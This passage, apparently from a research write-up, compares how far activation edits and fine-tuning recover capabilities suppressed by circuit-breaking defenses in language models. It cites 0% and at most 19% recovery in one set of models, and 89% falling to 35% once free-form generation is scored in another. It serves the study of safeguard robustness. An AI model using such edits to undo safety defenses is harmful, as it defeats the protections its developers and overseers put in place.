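For circuit-breaking, the answer can depend heavily on the test. In the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, setting activations to their unlocked position recovered none of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They suggest that the defense scrambles the activations again after any fixed edit. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the same edit seemed to recover 89% when only the scores for the answer letters counted. When the model wrote freely,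 much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%.
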